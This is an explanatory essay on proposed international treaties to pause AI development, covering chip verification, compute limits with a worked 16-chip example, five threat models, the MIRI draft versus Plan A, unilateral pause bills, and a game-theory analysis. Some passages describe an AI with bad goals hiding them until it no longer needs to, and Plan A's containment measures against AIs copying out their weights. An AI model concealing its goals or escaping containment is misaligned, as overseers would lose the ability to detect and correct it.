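Most of this requires no new technology. Inspectors with access could immediately start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

The inspectors would then have to check what the chips are doing. Chips need much faster connections for training AI models than for running them, at least with the methods of 2025, so inspectors could require slow cables that let a chatbot run but prevent large-scale training. They could also measure power use, or ask the owner what the chips had computed and run the same computation again to see if the results matched.

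People can already do some of this in person, but chips that reliably report their own use don't exist yet. To work between rival governments, these chips would have to withstand tampering by a government that owns them. Scher and colleagues expect developing them to take two to five more years, and modifying existing chips to take another year or two after that.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that countries could verify some agreements with existing hardware, and that a serious effort could, within a few years, let them verify what data centers do. Alexander estimates that Plan A's technology would take one to two years.

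In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya calls the field "emerging" and asks experts to point out mistakes in his design. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, another version of the same draft, objected that the system fails if a government can build data centers the inspectors don't know about. Cankaya agreed that this is a very important problem but left it outside his design, which checks what chips do and so is only useful once someone has found them.

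Limits on research are harder to enforce, since a few people can do it without a data center. The MIRI draft would have each country set up an agency that stays in touch with its AI researchers. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in former AI companies. The draft argues that this is feasible because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and the draft acknowledges that a few researchers could work on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers.

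Whistleblowers could reveal what satellites and inspectors miss. Under the MIRI draft, countries would have to protect people who report hidden chips or secret research, and offer them and their families asylum. The draft would also bar contracts that forbid employees to report violations. The UN brief lists whistleblower protection among its methods, and warns that companies' own reports can't replace outside oversight.

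Any member could request an inspection of a site if there were credible evidence against it. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could block inspections on its own territory and stop the council from punishing it. To compensate, both would run their own checks through their intelligence services, which don't need the council's permission.

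Inspectors already do similar work under other treaties. The IAEA, for example, monitors over 700 nuclear facilities. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a co-author of the MIRI draft says such treaties show that countries have done something similar before, but warns against concluding that this one would be normal or easy.

### A worked example with 16 chips

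The MIRI draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total computing power, without registering them. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. Anyone can calculate how long those chips would take to train a model at the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision and about twice as many at 8-bit precision, which is less exact. Chips run below full speed during training, partly because they have to wait for data. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit precision and 50% utilization, which gives about 989 trillion operations per second per chip.

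16 chips × 989 × 10^12 = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) = 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 731 days

The chips would have to run for two years without stopping. The paper's estimate is almost the same, 730.7 days, based on assumptions it calls "realistic but optimistic". At 16-bit precision with the same utilization, training would take four years.

The same calculation gives the times for the other limits and for larger clusters. The last column shows when the authors expect governments to have registered all clusters above each size.

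| Number of H100s | 10^22 FLOP (permission needed) | 10^23 FLOP (post-training limit) | 10^24 FLOP (training ceiling) | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |

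A huge data center could exceed the ceiling in an afternoon, so governments would have to find those first. Sixteen chips are much too slow to be a practical way to exceed it. But they could exceed the post-training limit in 73 days, so someone with half a million dollars could make a large, illegal change to a downloaded model, if the model fits in the chips' memory. The paper's explanation for choosing 16 chips compares that number only with the 10^22 and 10^24 limits.

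The timetable is also slower than the draft's own rules require. Article V gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but under the timetable, governments could take up to two years to find the smallest ones. By then, a hidden cluster just over the limit could have finished a forbidden training run.

### What happens as training gets cheaper

These times assume that training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP two years from now, and 16 chips could train it in 81 days. To keep the same degree of control, governments would have to register anyone with more than one or two chips.

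Eventually a home computer might be enough, and the authors don't want governments to monitor those. This is their main argument for restricting research. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of progress.

PauseAI's limit shows how quickly such a number can become outdated. PauseAI set its limit at GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and put the corresponding computation at 10^25 FLOP. If the computation needed for the same performance has fallen by two-thirds every year since then, a developer in December 2026 could match GPT-4 with about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 60 times less. This estimate is rough because the trend may have changed, but it means a developer could now train a model far better than GPT-4 without exceeding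 10^25 FLOP.

Some powerful models already fall under PauseAI's computation limit. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues describe both as close to the best models of 2025.

They would still fail PauseAI's test of expected capability, and failing one test is enough for the ban to apply. Taken literally, the proposal would now forbid training almost any competitive chatbot, even one no better than those already in use, unless someone could guarantee its safety. A speaker who mentions only the 10^25 FLOP limit makes the proposal sound much milder than it is. The MIRI ceiling would rule out new models the size of these two based on computation alone.

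### Other weaknesses the authors admit

Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so the MIRI ceiling is a guess. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They also warn that a government might run a secret project and that a different kind of AI might need far fewer chips.

Another weakness is that the MIRI draft relies on a judgment from August 2025. It puts few restrictions on running existing models because they didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence at the time. If a model could do substantial AI research by itself, running it would be dangerous too, and governments would need more intrusive checks on how people use it. Anyone explaining the draft now should ask whether the 2025 judgment still holds for the latest models.

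Plan A has a time limit partly because the AI Futures Project, which wrote it, expects the deal to fall apart eventually. *Introducing Plan A* points out that the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Another reason is that 1.5% of chips would go undetected. The project calculates that a country secretly using them would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, so it wants to finish the work on alignment before then. The project itself calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of".

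PauseAI expects training to become so cheap that someone could build a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on a home computer. It suggests that governments consider limiting the publication of new training methods and the development of faster chips.

People disagree about how far a treaty should go in restricting ideas, but they can also misread the text. When the AI Futures Project announced Plan A, a reader who had only skimmed it objected that it did nothing to slow research into more efficient training. Someone replied with passages from the plan describing measures that would slow it. The reader then made a narrower objection, that Plan A doesn't punish researchers for sharing their discoveries, and the argument moved from what the plan said to whether it should go further. Kokotajlo's side answered that such restrictions would have some benefits but would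 also make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI.

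## Working out how the requirements change with the danger assumed

One person may want AI paused because they fear a homemade virus, and another because they fear losing their job as an accountant. A treaty that protected one of them might do nothing for the other, so nobody can say what a pause would require without first saying which danger it is meant to prevent.

Five dangers come up often: losing control of a superintelligence, a runaway rise in capability once AI does AI research, misuse by criminals or terrorists, one company or government gaining decisive power, and mass job loss. Each leads to harm through different steps, and a treaty has to interrupt them somewhere. To work out the treaty's terms, a speaker can ask which activity must stop, how many countries must join, whether existing copies of models matter, how long the pause must last, and what would justify ending it.

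The question about copies is about model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run it. Once a company puts the weights online, nobody can recall every copy.

Scher and colleagues wrote the MIRI draft mainly to prevent an AI takeover. They think a halt would also help against war, unemployment and misuse, and that people could support it for those reasons alone. But a treaty designed for one danger may only slightly reduce another.

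### Loss of control of a superintelligence

In this threat model, a developer trains a superintelligence that has unintended goals, because training shapes an AI's behavior without letting anyone set its goals directly. People then can't switch it off. Scher and colleagues think human extinction would plausibly follow, either because the AI acts to stop people from building rivals or as a side effect of pursuing its other goals.

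By the last step no law can help, so the treaty has to stop the training and restrict research that would make such training much cheaper.

The outcome would be the same whoever built the AI, so the treaty has to cover every country where someone could build it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are for matching today's best models, and Scher and colleagues add that nobody knows how far those models are from superintelligence. Not every country would have to join willingly, since the coalition could pressure the rest.

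Existing weights matter little here as long as the models are too weak to take over or to help much in building a system that could take over. The weights could still give a secret project a head start. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to Plan A, warns that leaked weights would greatly speed up such projects.

The pause can't have a fixed end date, because nobody knows how long alignment will take to solve. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. To end the pause, governments would need strong evidence that alignment methods work, and good test results might not provide it. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo says that a very smart AI with bad goals might realize that its goals are bad and hide them until it no longer had to.

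### A runaway rise in capability

Once AIs can do AI research, they could start an intelligence explosion, the loop of self-improvement that Plan A aims to prevent. Scher and colleagues say this loop could produce far superhuman AI within months or a few years. They cite independent experts whose median estimates for when AI research will be automated range from 2028 to 2033. Kokotajlo's own median is the end of 2028.

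This danger requires different treaty terms from the first one, though people often treat it as part of the first because the loop could end in a superintelligence nobody controls. A company could start the loop by running a model it had already trained. A limit on training would then come too late, so governments would have to control inference as well.

Plan A would separate inference used for AI research from other inference. *AI 2040 transparency plan* would restrict AIs that do AI research to the monitored data centers where companies train new models, under specially designed controls. Chatbots for customers would run in other data centers with lighter rules. In an interview, Kokotajlo also mentions a smaller step that one country could take first. It could require companies to use, for example, 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and development.

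The loop requires a strong model and many chips, at least with current methods, so fewer countries matter at the start. Plan A would begin with the United States and China and eventually include every country that has a major AI program or helps make the chips. If a developer released the weights of a model that could do AI research, anyone with enough chips could start the loop, and governments would have to rely on controlling the chips.

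A complete halt may be unnecessary under this threat model. Kokotajlo wants research to continue at a regular pace, with progress every year. Governments could allow each advance after checking the previous one, and lift the special limits once they had shown they could keep up.

The governments would still face difficult cases. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes one from Plan A's story. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results on an AI that could learn on the job from small amounts of data. The method could be worth a lot of money, but it could also bring the loop closer. The governments couldn't use a limit on the size of training runs to decide whether to allow it.

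The *Pacing the Frontier* letter is about this danger. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed it. Larsen, who works on Plan A, quotes its request for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Anyone who cites the letter as a call to stop all AI is misreading it.

### Misuse by criminals or terrorists

If the assumed danger is misuse, the AI does what its user wants, such as helping to design a virus or break into a hospital's computers. It doesn't have to be superintelligent or have goals of its own, and it may already exist.

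The treaty therefore has to restrict access to dangerous models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests and close accounts, but if it publishes the weights, users can remove the safeguards and run the model in private. Published weights matter more for this danger than for any other, and if even one country allows their publication, people everywhere can get them.

Under Plan A, companies would have to log what AIs do in dangerous fields, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics. Most ordinary use could stay private, although companies would still filter it for misuse.

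A pause on new models would give defenders time. Scher and colleagues think it may eventually be possible to secure all critical computer systems, but they expect AI to be able to attack them before then. If no stronger attackers appeared in the meantime, engineers could use today's models to find and fix the weaknesses. They are less hopeful about biological weapons, because attacks may remain cheap while defense remains impractical. So governments might be able to lift limits on AI's hacking skills years before limits on its biology skills.

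### One company or government gaining decisive power

In this threat model, one developer gets far ahead of the rest and uses its obedient AIs to overpower its rivals or its own country's institutions. Scher and colleagues warn that perhaps one to ten people would control a superintelligence built under present conditions. Kokotajlo argues that a president can't use a nuclear arsenal to become dictator at home, but that superintelligence would also be extremely effective in domestic politics.

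If the danger is that someone uses AI to seize power, the treaty has to stop any one party from building a decisive lead, especially in secret. An exemption for military projects would defeat that purpose. The only countries that must join are those that could build such a lead, at first the United States and China. Solving alignment wouldn't remove this danger and could make it worse, since a would-be dictator needs AIs that obey.

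Economic growth could also create a lead. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander imagines the American economy growing by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. After ten years, the American economy would be about nine times larger relative to China's than it was at the start. Plan A would therefore confine AI-driven industry to special zones that all the parties could monitor, and would limit how fast each country could add robots and chips.

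Publishing model weights reduces the danger of concentrated power but increases the danger of misuse, because it spreads power among more people, including terrorists. Plan A's compromise is to publish nearly all AI research, keep the weights secure, and let the public use the models. Axios lists spreading power across more companies and countries among the plan's main aims.

The compromise would let more algorithms leak. *AI 2040 transparency plan* gives a "very rough" estimate that about 67% of new algorithms would leak if companies published their research, compared with 14% if researchers had to stay inside sealed data centers. The plan accepts the leaks because it treats bad regulation as a greater concern than secret projects.

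A pause meant to prevent concentrated power could end once several developers in different countries had similar AIs, and courts and the public could see what values and instructions those AIs had. People who worry most about this danger also have reason to ask who would run the treaty, since its controls on chips and researchers would give governments new powers.

### Mass job loss

Companies might stop employing people if AI can do the same work more cheaply. This could happen even if the AI were safe, obedient and available to everyone. To prevent it, governments would have to limit the use of AI and robots in place of workers.

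If the danger is job loss, one country could start by itself. It could tax automation, restrict it in some occupations, or pay people who lose their jobs. Its companies would face pressure from foreign competitors with cheaper AI labor, so an agreement with trading partners would help. But the policy could do some good before everyone joined. Employers could run models with published weights on their own computers, where the rules would be harder to enforce.

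Such limits could end when people had a secure income without work, but government payments might not be secure enough. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* discusses the argument that these payments would depend on the state continuing to support people whose labor had become almost worthless. In the past, workers could strike if the government ignored them, but a strike would achieve nothing if robots did all the work.

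### The five dangers side by side

| Danger | What must stop | Who must join | Do copies of weights matter? | How long | What would justify ending it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Training toward superintelligence, and research that makes it much cheaper | Every country where someone could build it, willingly or under pressure | Little while existing models are weak, though they could help a secret project | Unknown, possibly decades | Strong evidence that alignment methods work |
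| Runaway capability | Unlimited use of AI for AI research, and training AIs that could do it | Countries with major AI programs or a part in making chips | A lot, once a released model can do AI research | Until governments can check each advance before the next | Proof that they can keep up |
| Misuse | Open access to dangerous models, including publishing their weights | Every country where someone could host or publish one | More than for any other danger | Until defenses catch up, which may differ by type of attack | Defenses that work |
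| Decisive power | Secret or one-sided progress | Countries that could take a decisive lead | They spread power but also help terrorists | Until nobody can use AI to seize control | Similar AIs in many hands, with public oversight |
| Job loss | Replacing workers with AI and robots | One country can start, and trading partners make it easier | Somewhat, since employers could run them privately | Until people can live without wages | A secure income for people without work |

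The MIRI draft fits the first row best. Plan A mainly addresses runaway capability and decisive power, and predicts that the time it buys will help with loss of control.

### Mistakes that come from mixing up the dangers

Some false beliefs about a pause treaty come from applying what is true of one danger to another. For example, someone who has learned what a pause would do about superintelligence may assume it would do the same about terrorism.

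**"A limit on training would stop terrorists from using AI."** The limit would stop developers from giving terrorists stronger models, but it wouldn't take away the models they already have. If a downloaded model could help someone make a weapon before the treaty took effect, it could still do so afterward. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want governments to act before anyone trains such a model.

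The opposite mistake is to call a limit on training useless against misuse. If today's models can't yet help with the worst attacks, preventing the training of stronger models could greatly reduce the danger.

**"Only the United States and China need to agree."** This mistake is easy to make because both the MIRI draft and Plan A would start with these two countries. An agreement between them might be enough to prevent either from gaining a decisive lead over the other, as long as no third country comes close. It would be enough to prevent loss of control only for a while, since any developer could cause the disaster. It might not prevent misuse, because a country outside the agreement could publish a dangerous model that anyone could download.

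Alexander's view that Plan A could work without other countries is a forecast about how long chips and expertise will stay concentrated, so an explainer should present it as a forecast.

**"Pausing the most advanced AI would protect people's jobs."** In Plan A's scenario, it doesn't. The near-total pause on stronger AI begins around 2035, when AIs match top human experts at almost all tasks. By then AIs can do most paid work, and companies can keep using and copying them during the pause. Only 8% of Americans have jobs in 2036 and 2037, while the pause is in effect.

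Meanwhile, the economy grows faster than any country's ever has. According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, American output grows by a bit over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, doubling about every 14 months. The average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year, according to a footnote in the plan that a reader quotes in a comment on *AI 2040*.

This wealth is meant to replace wages. Alexander describes a "citizen's dividend" that pays each American $25,000 a year when it starts in 2033 and $1.6 million by 2035, adjusted for falling prices. *Job less utopia* points out that people in other countries receive less. Kokotajlo expects people to have more than they materially need but finds the social effects hard to predict, and his interview describes the period as "bewildering and scary".

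Plan A includes limits on robots and chips that could slow job losses. In 2032 the United States is allowed up to 80 million robots, and a permit for one more costs about $200,000. The reviewer doubts that the limits would come in time, because he expects a large shock to employment around 2031 without regulation. He also thinks the growth forecast is too high and guesses 30% to 60% a year. These are disputes about forecasts, so a reader can reject every number in the story and still understand correctly that the pause in it wouldn't save most jobs.

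An earlier pause would protect more jobs. If developers stopped now, as the MIRI draft would require, workers whom only a stronger AI could replace would keep their jobs longer. But companies would keep finding uses for existing models. According to Kokotajlo's interview, AI frozen at its July 2026 level would still transform society over 20 years about as much as the internet did.

### Where MIRI and Plan A disagree

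MIRI and the AI Futures Project propose different treaties because they disagree about what a pause achieves and about how much computing power a superintelligence would need.

Scher and colleagues see delay as valuable in itself, and they want governments to be able to wait for decades. Governments can end the halt early if the problem turns out to be easy, but it would be much harder to extend a five-year pause after companies had prepared to start again.

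Plan A treats delay as useful only if safety research catches up with AI's abilities before the deal collapses. One author has estimated a roughly 35–40% chance, with a wide margin of error, that such a deal would dissolve or become badly impaired within five years. He argues that if the deal failed after three years of a complete halt, people would have gained time but little help from better AIs, whereas after three years of Plan A, those AIs would already have done a lot of alignment research.

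Alexander also argues against waiting too long. Training could eventually need so little computing power that a university's computers would be enough, and then neither side could verify that the other was complying. A longer wait also leaves more time for a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that advanced AI might have helped people avoid. Because of these dangers, he thinks the delay should last decades at most.

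Plan A would have AIs do much of the alignment research. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could finish it in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers could do it in a few years if they were as good as human researchers, thought 100 times faster and were honest.

Scher and colleagues reply that this plan "might work" but would be an irresponsible gamble. The first AIs as capable as people may not be good enough to solve alignment quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous. Developers would also have to know that the AIs were aligned, or be able to get useful work from AIs that weren't. Scher and colleagues consider both unlikely.

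Plan A treats the AIs as possible enemies. In Alexander's description, guards search people for USB drives, and the data centers' internet connections are so slow that an AI would need decades to copy its weights out. AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behavior and report it to people. Alexander says these measures wouldn't hold a superintelligence, which is why the plan pauses at the level of top human experts. The two sides therefore disagree about whether an AI can be capable enough to solve alignment and still weak enough to contain.

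They differ less about the risk than this suggests. Plan A would let the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if something like Plan A happened.

Some critics think Plan A would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous, because countries would keep building data centers while holding back better AI software. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares this to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with wooden structures. If the deal failed, the runaway rise in capability would be much faster than if nobody had paused. Kokotajlo agrees that countries could restart the race with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power.

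His answer is the plan's provision for destroying hardware, which the blogger thezvi calls "mutually assured compute destruction" in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. *Plan A by AI 2040* is unsure how well this would work, but also questions whether speed is the main problem. By the time the deal failed, researchers would know more about alignment, which it expects to reduce the risk.

The second disagreement is about small groups. The MIRI draft restricts research in case someone finds a way to build AI with far fewer chips. Under Plan A, companies would publish their research, and small groups everywhere could read it.

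Plan A's defenders make two arguments for this. The first, from a discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, is that there have been few sudden improvements in AI design that work with much less computing power than the leading models use. The second is that publication makes dangerous research less profitable. For example, companies might want AIs that reason in a form people can't read, because such AIs could be more capable. But according to *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a company would have little reason to give up readable reasoning if its competitors could immediately copy the result.

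Critics respond that a single breakthrough would be enough, and that nobody can take it back once it is public. They also point out that researchers freely shared many of the ideas behind today's AI without expecting a large profit. The rarity of past breakthroughs makes another one less likely in any given year, but it is weaker evidence that none would happen during a pause lasting decades.

Plan S, a stricter version of Plan A's deal, would come closer to MIRI's position. Under Plan S, as quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, AI research becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists, and progress is at least ten times slower. The reviewer doubts that a taboo would be enough. He expects that enforcement would need intrusive, AI-assisted surveillance, and he expects more conflict over what counts as forbidden research than there is over cloning.

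### One question under three threat models

Suppose someone at a public talk asks whether we would be safe if America and China both stopped training bigger models tomorrow. The speaker should first ask which danger the person has in mind.

If the listener fears a superintelligence that nobody can control, the speaker could answer:

A pause in only some countries would make people safer for a while, but developers elsewhere could carry on and, according to one draft treaty, would probably catch up in a couple of years. So the agreement would have to cover the rest of the world too and limit research that makes training cheaper. It might need to last for decades, because nobody knows how long it will take to make dangerous AI safe.

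If the listener fears terrorists, the answer changes:

"A pause wouldn't stop people from using models they've already downloaded, including any that can help with an attack. It would keep developers from building more dangerous ones and give us time to improve our defenses. To do more, countries would have to control who can use dangerous models and stop anyone from publishing them. Countries that have never trained a leading model would have to do this too, because one upload is enough to spread a model."

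And if the listener is an accountant who fears being out of work:

"Your job could still be at risk, because your employer could keep using the AI that already exists. Stopping development now might protect you from being replaced by a better AI. For more protection, you could ask for limits on replacing workers with AI, or for a guaranteed income. Our government could start on either without waiting for China."

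## Explaining the difference between stopping together and stopping alone

"If we pause, China will win" is one of the central arguments against strict limits on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. Some people who say this think a pause treaty would stop only their own country, which is a misconception, because China would have to stop too. Others know this but expect China to refuse or cheat, a forecast that may be right. A speaker can find out which view someone holds by asking, "Do you mean that China wouldn't have to stop, or that it would refuse or cheat?"

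### Alexander's dialogue

Scott Alexander made fun of this misconception with an invented conversation in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). A supporter of a pause suggests that the United States negotiate an agreement with China that both sides could check and enforce. The opponent answers, "We can't unilaterally pause AI!" The supporter explains again that both countries would stop, and gets the same answer.

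The supporter then tries to guess whether the real objection is that China would refuse to sign or would break the agreement, that a pause would sacrifice too many of AI's benefits, or that it would take away existing chatbots. The supporter answers each one, but the opponent ignores the answers and is still complaining about unilateral pauses when someone cuts off his microphone.

The supporter objects that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause" and quotes three advocates. PauseAI writes that it is primarily asking for an international pause under a treaty that China must also sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Alexander calls the most famous supporter of a pause, writes that he wants enough major powers to declare themselves willing to stop so that no country falls behind by agreeing. He isn't asking any country to stop its research alone. David Krueger, the main speaker at a recent round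 of protests, proposes three steps: company leaders agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China do, then the rest of the world. He points out that the United States doesn't pause alone at any step. The supporter challenges anyone who has heard a demand for a unilateral pause to say who made it.

Many readers of Astral Codex Ten complained that the opponent in the dialogue was a straw man. Another reader replied that discussions with two prominent opponents of a pause had gone almost exactly like it. Either way, the dialogue is a poor choice for persuading an opponent. One reader with no strong view said he couldn't use it in a debate because it would insult the other person. The supporter's guesses are more useful, since a speaker can turn each of them into a sincere question.

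### Who does want a unilateral pause

Several people and groups fit Alexander's challenge, including PauseAI itself. In the October 2024 version of its proposal page, PauseAI writes that "individual countries can and should implement this measure right now". It singles out the United States, or even just California, because nearly all the leading AI companies are there. It explains only afterward that countries won't give up a competitive advantage for long unless others do the same, so the world needs a treaty. PauseAI seems to want a national pause as a start and a treaty to make it last. This is consistent with the statement Alexander quotes, which includes the word "primarily", but someone who read only the top of the page would reasonably conclude that PauseAI wants America to stop first.

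The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece opposing Senator Bernie Sanders, reports that he demanded that three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, "pause AI development" and warned that he and his Senate colleagues would act if they didn't.

Sanders has also written two bills. The one he introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026 would ban the construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI, so the ban would end with an American law, whatever China did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by his office, cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Amodei in support of the bill. But Hassabis had said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei had said he favored trying to slow down if other countries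 also did. Their statements therefore don't support a moratorium in one country.

The other bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders proposed with Casar. According to Axios, Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill would ban it permanently. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that companies would also have to stop work on the strongest AI models for a time, until the government has set up and fully staffed a Department of Artificial Intelligence and the department has written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval before releasing an advanced model. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their right to operate and have to surrender their technology for destruction.

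Judging by the sponsors' own descriptions, the pause would not depend on other countries. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, says the pause would end once an American regulator has rules and a review process in place. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, lists international agreements as a separate aim, together with export controls. The sponsors' later press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, promises an "immediate pause". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the new department would have to work with the State Department toward agreements to ban superintelligence. The government would therefore have to seek a treaty, but American companies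 would have to stop without waiting for one.

Part of this unilateral restriction would be permanent. Once the department had written its rules, American companies could resume developing advanced AI, but they still couldn't build superintelligence. Casar told reporters that the bill also bans "AI building AI". Chinese companies could do both unless their own government stopped them. The sponsors narrowed the definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and unveiling it. At first, it included any system that matched human performance across a broad range of tasks. In the later press release, it includes only systems that exceed human performance across most domains or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

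So when ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objected that the plan would "hand China a strategic advantage", it was criticizing something the plan's sponsors had really proposed. How large the advantage would be is disputed. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company might catch up in around six months, which suggests that the United States would lose only part of its lead in a pause of a few weeks. But the bill doesn't limit its pause to a few weeks, and the government could easily need more than six months to set up a department and write the rules.

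Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory national pause without an international agreement. According to Roll Call, he said that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That supports regulation but doesn't answer the question about China. Sanders came closer to answering it. He told the Associated Press that avoiding the most dangerous AI would require cooperation with China, and recalled that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. But that treaty limited both countries, so it is a better argument for a pause treaty than for pausing first.

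Other campaigners reject a unilateral halt as firmly as their opponents do. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* argues for an international ban on superintelligence with a system to enforce it, and calls an American ban on new data centers "unilateral disarmament". The Washington Free Beacon uses the same phrase against Sanders.

| Proposal | Would the United States have to stop before China agreed? | What it seeks from other countries |
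|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | No | A coalition led by the United States and China |
| Krueger's steps | No | A conditional pause by both countries, then by the rest |
| ControlAI | No | A worldwide ban on superintelligence |
| PauseAI's proposal page | Yes | A treaty signed by all UN members |
| Data center moratorium | Yes, for new data centers | Its end does not depend on them |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Yes | Agreements to ban superintelligence, pursued separately |

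### Whose mistake it is

Alexander is right that the treaty proposals do not call for America to stop alone, but "almost nobody" is an exaggeration. Sanders and Casar want a pause that starts in one country. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed their bill, and 68% of likely voters backed it in a September poll, as Common Dreams reported.

Listeners who have just heard a treaty with China described and still attack a unilateral pause are at fault for the misreading. Their mistake is much more excusable when the speaker says only that "we" should "pause AI". They then have to guess who "we" are, and an American who has read about Sanders will reasonably guess the United States. Advocates are responsible for that confusion and can clear it up more easily than their audience can.

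Supporters also need to say what should happen if China refuses. One reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the United States could then pause anyway or carry on, and thought supporters' rhetoric strongly suggested they would rather pause. Krueger avoids this suspicion by calling each of the first two steps in his plan conditional. A speaker describing his plan could say, "The United States would stop only if China stopped too." An accurate description of the Sanders–Casar bill would be, "American companies would stop first, and our government would try to get other countries to join."

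### The race as a game

Two people can understand that a treaty would bind both countries and still disagree about whether either would keep it. A simple game shows why. Two countries each choose to pause or to race, without knowing the other's choice. The invented numbers below measure how good each outcome is for your country.

| | The other country pauses | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
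| Your country pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Your country races | 5 or 3 | 1 |

If both countries pause, each gets a payoff of 4, because neither is in danger or falls behind. If both race, each gets 1. A country that pauses while the other races gets 0. The payoff for racing alone depends on whether winning would benefit the country that wins.

Suppose first that it pays 5. Call the chance that the other country pauses *p*. On average, your country gets:

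Pausing: 4 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p

Racing: 5 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 4p + 1

Racing is better by 1 whatever the other country does. Its leaders can make the same calculation, so both countries race and get 1 each, although each would have got 4 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that racing alone pays only 3, because the winner may lose control of its AI. The value of pausing is still 4p, but racing is worth less:

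Racing: 3 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1

Pausing is better when 4p > 2p + 1, which means p > 1/2.

If there is a 70% chance that the other country will pause, pausing is worth 2.8 and racing 2.4. If the chance is only 30%, pausing is worth 1.2 and racing 1.6. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for a hare if they don't trust each other to help.

Only one number changed, and it changed because of the threat model. Someone who mainly fears Chinese power, and trusts the winner to control its AI, will put the value of racing alone at 5. Someone who fears a superintelligence that nobody can control has to subtract something for that danger. Say that winning is worth 5 if the AI stays under control and −15 if it doesn't, and that the chance of losing control is 10%:

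0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−15) = 3

A person can prefer a joint pause without thinking disaster is likely. With a 5% chance of losing control, racing alone would be worth 4, the same as pausing together. Anyone who thought the risk was below 5% would face the prisoner's dilemma again.

An out-of-control AI would also harm a country that had paused. If the same 10% risk applies whenever any country races, the two numbers in the right-hand column fall to −1.5 for pausing and −0.6 for racing. Pausing is then better when p is above about 47%, so the result hardly changes.

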